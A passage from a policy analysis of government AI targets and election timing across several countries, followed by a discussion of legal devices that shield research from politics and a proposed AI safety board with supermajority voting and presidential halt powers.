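A government can set AI targets for inputs, such as money and computing power; for use, such as the share of businesses that have adopted AI; or for capability, meaning what a system can do. Inputs are the easiest to guarantee because governments can buy them.

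| Program and target | Date | Nearby election or party congress | What it counts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: demonstrate the Genesis platform | August 2026 | Midterms, November 2026 | Capability of the platform | Video shown in July 2026 |
| US: reliable quantum computers | 2028 | Presidential election, November 2028 | Capability | Competition began in September 2026 |
| US: double research productivity | About 2035 | Presidential election, November 2036 | Research results | No agreed measure |
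| China: keep pace with the leading countries in AI | 2020 | Congress, October 2022 | Capability and industry size | Capability goal too vague to judge |
| China: lead the world in some areas of AI | 2025 | Congress expected in 2027 | Capability and industry size | Industry goal met early |
| China: become the world's main center of AI innovation | 2030 | Congress expected in 2032 | Capability and industry size | Not yet due |
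| China: over 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents | 2027 | Congress expected in 2027 | Use | Not yet due |
| South Korea: models with 95 percent of the leaders' performance | 2027 | Parliamentary election, April 2028 | Capability | Two of the first five teams eliminated in January 2026 |
| UK: twentyfold increase in public AI computing | 2030 | General election due by August 2029 | Inputs | Not yet due |
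| EU: triple data center capacity | 2030–2032 | European Parliament election, June 2029 | Inputs | Not yet due |

China's State Council set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). It published the plan three months before a Communist Party congress, the meeting every five years at which the party chooses its leaders. But the target dates match the last years of China's five-year economic plans, not the congresses. The 2025 target included a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan, and government researchers estimated that the industry had already passed 500 billion in 2022. The goal of leading the world in "some" technologies was vague enough for the government to claim success almost regardless of the results.

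China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The first target falls in the same year as the next Communist Party congress. Local officials hoping for promotion then would have a reason to report high adoption, whether or not people found the systems useful. But 2027 may just be a convenient first checkpoint on the way to 2030.

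South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national AI models with public support, and planned to review them about every six months until two remained in 2027. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI and Naver, the country's best-known internet company. Naver's model did not meet the independence requirement because it used a component from a Chinese company. The ministry then opened a place for another team. The eliminations showed that a government can enforce the results of a scheduled review against a prominent company, although this review assessed the models' performance and independence, not whether they were dangerous.

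The Korean target also rises over time, because the ministry compares its teams with the world's best models, which keep improving. A team that stopped for six months to fix a safety problem would fall further behind and could be eliminated. This puts schedule pressure on developers even if no one in government mentions an election.

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) and the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) both set computing targets with deadlines after the next election. Labour's reversal over the Edinburgh supercomputer shows that such promises may do little to bind a new government.

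### Testing the credit-claiming explanation

The dates only weakly support the idea that officials timed Genesis news for the midterms. The program had about six large announcements in its first year: awards in December, the list of challenges in February, a call for applications in March, the summit in July, the quantum competition in September and more awards in October. The last three came in the 104 days before the election, counting the day of the summit.

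If officials had chosen dates at random through the year, an average of 1.7 of the six would have fallen in that period, and three or more would have done so about 23 percent of the time. That figure makes the cluster look more unusual than it was, because the period's starting point, the day of the summit, was chosen after seeing the dates.

The budget year could explain the timing more simply. AIP reported that the July announcement came alongside a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2028, with instructions for preparing agencies' next budget requests. Agencies also tend to award a lot of money around the end of the fiscal year on September 30. A comparison with 2027, which has no federal general election, would help separate the two explanations. If Genesis announcements cluster between July and October again that year, the budget calendar will be the better explanation. If they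 are spread out in 2027 and cluster again in 2028, elections will look more important.

Rivalry with China features heavily in Trump's order and explains the program's general urgency, but it doesn't explain why an announcement would come in October instead of December. Ordinary management explains most of the deadlines set in days. Credit-claiming is clearest in the wording, which officials can change quickly without speeding up any experiments. The wording attaches the president's name to the program, uses his new term for AI, and gives the 50 states a prominent place.

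### Targets without safety conditions

None of these programs has produced a model that matches the best from the leading American companies, though that is not really the aim of Genesis. Its platform lets researchers choose from models that companies have trained, and the companies supply much of the computing power. Political pressure on Genesis would therefore mostly speed up the use of AI in research, whereas a government-owned frontier project would also have to decide whether to train the next model.

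None of the targets in the table depends on a model passing a safety test. Trump's order contains rules on classification, cybersecurity and vetting users, and Gil said his teams were using AI to attack their own defenses. These measures protect the platform from spies and hackers, but they do not specify a test result that would stop the department from training or using a model. At the House hearing, lawmakers asked about the dangers of AI agents acting without limits, which is closer to the problem a pause would address.

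China's 2017 plan comes closest to setting a dated safety target. By 2025 the government was to have the first AI laws and ethical rules in place and be able to assess and control AI's security risks. But the plan did not require officials to be able to control these risks before advancing AI capabilities, so they could meet the capability target while missing the safety target.

Different kinds of targets put pressure on different safety decisions. A country can meet a target for computing power on schedule without releasing anything dangerous, though idle chips are expensive and officials will want to use them. A target for use creates pressure to release systems and to overlook reports that they work badly. A target for capability creates pressure to train a stronger model and to choose easy tests for judging whether it meets the target.

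A government may also want to speed up testing itself. One of the July challenges is to use AI to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Faster tests may be as good as current ones, or better if AI finds faults that people miss. But before relying on them, the department would need to compare them with current tests on components with known faults, and a deadline would tempt officials to skip that comparison.

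## Rules that shield research from elections

A leader can speed up or hold back a research program by changing its budget, replacing the people who run it, or overruling their decisions. Governments have made rules to limit all three, but a determined leader can get around most of them.

| Device | What it protects | For how long | How a government can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget | Money | Seven years | Member governments can agree to revise it |
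| German research pact | Money | 2021 to 2030 | Parliaments still vote on each budget |
| British ten-year research settlements | Money | Ten years | A new government can change them |
| Director and board of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Appointments | Six-year terms | The president can fire them |
| Britain's Haldane principle | Decisions on individual grants | No end date | Ministers still set budgets and broad aims |
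| Britain's ARIA research agency | The agency's existence | Until 2032 | Ministers can cut its money, or Parliament can pass a new law |

### Money

The European Union sets its budget for seven years at a time, although voters elect the European Parliament every five years. Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, received €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2024, member governments took back about €2.1 billion, roughly 2 percent, because they needed money for Ukraine.

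Germany's federal and state governments promised the country's main research organizations 3 percent more money each year until 2030. The pact has outlasted two changes of chancellor. It gave less protection against inflation, since prices rose by almost 7 percent in 2022. Britain's Labour government has promised some research institutions ten-year budgets, twice the maximum length of a parliament. A later government could break that promise, just as Labour dropped the Conservatives' plan for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

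In the United States, Congress votes on research budgets every year. In 2025 it refused the Trump administration's attempt to cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) $9 billion budget by more than half (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*). NSF still froze or canceled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion that year and lost around a third of its employees, according to Harvey (2026) in *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board*. Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* reports that NSF granted scientists 51 percent less in 2025 than its average for 2015 to 2024.

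Elections do not explain these cuts well, because the cuts began soon after Trump took office and he could not run again. But they show how much a president can do to an agency even when Congress maintains its full budget. The safety staff of an AI project could likewise lose their jobs even if the project's safety budget were guaranteed.

### Fiscal rules

Fiscal rules are legal limits on deficits, debt, spending or revenue. They apply every year, so they should restrain a government that wants to spend more before an election. More than 100 countries had fiscal rules by 2021, up from about 20 in 1995.

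López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025), in *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, studied EU countries and their regions from 1995 to 2022. Strong fiscal rules tended to limit the rise in spending before national elections, but governments then cut taxes instead. This shift was larger when the incumbent was running for re-election, which suggests that governments cut taxes partly to win votes. Because countries with strong rules may differ from others in many ways, López-Villavicencio and Oriola tried to account for those differences by using the way such rules spread between countries.

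The rules work better in some countries than in others. López-Villavicencio and Oriola describe Germany and Sweden as successes, but say that Italy and France kept loosening their budgets around elections despite EU limits. The election-year spending increase that Afonso and colleagues found was also in EU countries, so such limits do not eliminate it.

Governments can also loosen the rules before an election. Across 99 countries between 1985 and 2020, governments had an average of 1.17 of the four main types of fiscal rule in force, but about 0.07 fewer in the year before a presidential election. That is equivalent to one country in 14 dropping a rule. The results for parliamentary elections were less consistent. The drop was larger where the ruling party had more power and where officials had more discretion over the rules. Some governments may have delayed adopting a new rule until after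 the vote rather than dropping an existing one.

An AI project could run into both problems. If Congress fixed the project's budget but not its schedule, a president could still move up a release. A president would also most want to weaken a safety rule in the months before an election. Congress could delay any weakening until after the next election while letting stricter rules take effect at once. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election.

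### Appointments

Long terms are meant to keep officials in place after the leader who appointed them leaves office. Trump appointed Sethuraman Panchanathan to a six-year term as NSF director in 2020, and he served throughout Joe Biden's presidency. He resigned in April 2025 as the agency began canceling more grants, according to *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026). The law had always let a president remove the director early, so the protection depended largely on presidents choosing not to.

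NSF has had no confirmed director since then, and its acting director planned to leave at the end of 2026. In November the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, canceled a vote on Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, saying O'Neill had failed to counter irresponsible decisions by the health secretary. According to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), the decision will probably fall to the next Senate, which Democrats will lead. The Senate can block a nominee it distrusts, but the post then goes to an acting head with no fixed term. The FDA also had an acting commissioner.

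The National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves its largest awards, seemed better protected. Its members serve staggered six-year terms, so a president would normally need more than four years to replace them all. On April 24, 2026, Trump fired all 22 members by email without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The White House later told Ramakrishnan that the board's powers might need updating. Keivan Stassun, one of the dismissed members, said NSF might now be easier to cut. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* that Trump has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised federal agencies.

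Until 2026, Congress could give some officials stronger protection against removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

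In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overturned a 1935 precedent. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

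The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenged her removal. The majority relied on the bank's distinct history. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this was in "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, Talking Points Memo reported.

### Central banks

Economists have measured the effects of central bank independence more thoroughly than those of any other rule that shields policy from elections. A government can win votes with cheap credit before an election, with the inflation coming afterwards, much as in Nordhaus's model. Many countries therefore leave interest rates to officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss.

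In 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear loss of growth or jobs. In 2009, Sami Alpanda and Adam Honig found looser monetary policy before elections in developing countries whose central banks lacked independence, but no such cycle in rich countries.

Critics doubt that the law itself produces these results. Adam Posen argued that in some countries powerful banks and investors oppose inflation, and that their opposition produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined many of the studies in 2010 and found that researchers had reported results selectively, but they still found an effect after correcting for this.

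An independent official can also give way voluntarily. White House tapes recorded Richard Nixon pressing the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election, when the law already protected the bank's governors.

The comparison between central banks and an AI safety board is weakest on how the public would judge results. Governments publish inflation figures every month, so people can see whether a central bank is doing its job. Voters would have no such figures for an AI safety board, and could easily mistake a careful board for a useless one.

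### Decisions

Some British rules protect decisions or institutions instead of particular officials. Under the Haldane principle, experts judge which research proposals deserve money, while ministers decide how much to spend and on what broad aims. A 2017 law requires ministers to consider the principle when they fund or direct UKRI, the main public research funder. This makes it harder for a minister to direct money to a favored laboratory, but not to announce a large new program before an election.

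ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research. The law that created it in 2022 prevents ministers from closing it before 2032. They can still cut its budget and give it orders in the interests of national security. If ministers had the same national security power over a frontier AI project, they could apply it to almost any decision.

### The proposed AI safety board

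Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an oversight board that would protect safety decisions in a state AI project. Congress would give the board authority over training a large model with more computing power than before, and over using a trained model for certain kinds of research inside the project. The members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks. They would judge technical safety and leave strategy, such as how to negotiate with a rival, to other officials.

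Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the AI board's members much as the government chooses those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members for the weapons site board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AI board's decisions would be binding, whereas the weapons site board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject.

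The AI board would need a supermajority to let a model past a checkpoint or to restart training after a pause. Suppose it had five members and needed four votes, and that each member independently had an 80 percent chance of voting to continue. The board would approve a model at any one checkpoint about 74 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent under a simple majority. A model would pass four checkpoints in a row about 30 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent under a simple majority. The real difference would be smaller, because the members would see the same evidence and often agree.

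The president could order an immediate halt alone but would need the board's agreement to restart. This rule would leave a president very little formal power to hurry the project before an election, but it could also make a president reluctant to stop it. A president unsure about a warning might order a two-week halt if they could end it themselves, but might wait for stronger evidence if two board members could keep the project closed past election day.

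### Who could override the board before an election

A president who could not outvote the board might still change its membership or avoid its authority.

| What a president might do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|
| Fire members who vote against a release | Count votes out of all five seats, whether or not they are filled |
| Appoint people who will approve anything | Senate confirmation and a list of candidates drawn up by scientists |
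| Train a model just below the computing limit | Let the board act on a model's abilities as well as its size |
| Describe a safety decision as a strategic one | Let the board decide which questions it covers |
| Move the work to another department | Apply the law to every federal AI project |

The *Slaughter* ruling makes the first of these much easier. The Court did not fully define executive power, and it left some room for bodies that exercise none. A board that only gave advice might qualify, but a president could ignore it. A board that could stop a government project would probably count as executive, and would lack a long history like the Federal Reserve's to support an exception.

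Congress could still set the board's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must reach decisions. It suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority to act. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require support from both parties.

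The effect of that rule depends on how Congress writes it. Suppose the two members from the other party oppose a release and the president fires them. If the law requires four fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve the release. If it requires four votes regardless of how many members are in office, they cannot, and the model stays in the laboratory until the Senate confirms a replacement.

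A Senate friendly to the president might confirm a replacement within weeks, so Congress could also require new members to serve for several months before voting on a checkpoint. No court has considered such a rule for a body like this. Lawsuits would be a poor defense because they can take too long. The Supreme Court ruled 15 months after Trump fired Slaughter, so a board member dismissed in the summer before an election could not count on a final ruling by election day.

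Hastings-Woodhouse bases the design partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Trump has already bypassed by having the Energy Department authorize his test reactors. An AI law that covered only one named project could be bypassed in a similar way.

A president who can fire officials will not always do so. Trump could have dismissed the FDA's commissioner over the vaccine rule in 2020 but did not. An AI board that worked in secret would be easier to dismiss quietly. Congress could require the president to announce any dismissal and give reasons, but a president might ignore the requirement. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required.

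### Democratic control

The main argument against shielding officials from a president, made by the majority in *Slaughter*, is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so officials answer to the public only if the president can dismiss them. Chief Justice John Roberts also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility." In an AI project, a president who could blame an independent board for an accident would have less reason to be careful.

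Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the ruling gave the president far more power. Elected members of Congress had created the independent agencies through laws that presidents signed, so the agencies' independence was itself a democratic choice. Slaughter said the decision would let presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs," according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

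The majority's argument also depends on voters knowing what the president has done and being able to correct it at the next election. Voters would know little about a secret AI project, and an election could not undo the release of a model's weights. Those are good reasons to put some decisions beyond a president's immediate control.

The case for letting the board decide how much danger the public should accept is weaker. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set the acceptable level of risk as well as judge whether a model meets it. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth taking depends on people's values as much as on technical knowledge. Britain divides a similar responsibility in monetary policy, where the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Congress could likewise set the limit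 on AI risk in public and leave the board to apply it. Legislators might choose a careless limit under pressure from an election or a rival country, but voters could at least see who had chosen it.

### Whether a shielded project could still be stopped

Protection from political pressure can also keep a dangerous project going. If an AI laboratory had ARIA's ten-year guarantee, a government elected on a promise to close it would need a new law to do so. Long contracts would make closing it expensive too.

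The board itself might favor continuing development. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to employ many of the people who now work at AI companies, which would leave fewer independent experts to oversee it. The proposal also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. If Congress filled the board with enthusiasts and courts protected them from dismissal, the board could keep approving new models after the public and the president had become worried.

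The president's power to order a halt is the main safeguard against this. But under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a supermajority of the board could apparently vote to resume training after any pause, even one the president had ordered. Congress could close that gap by requiring both the president and the board to agree before training restarts. Either could then stop the project. An elected leader who feared an accident could still halt the work in an election year, but one who wanted a breakthrough to announce would have to persuade the board to restart training.
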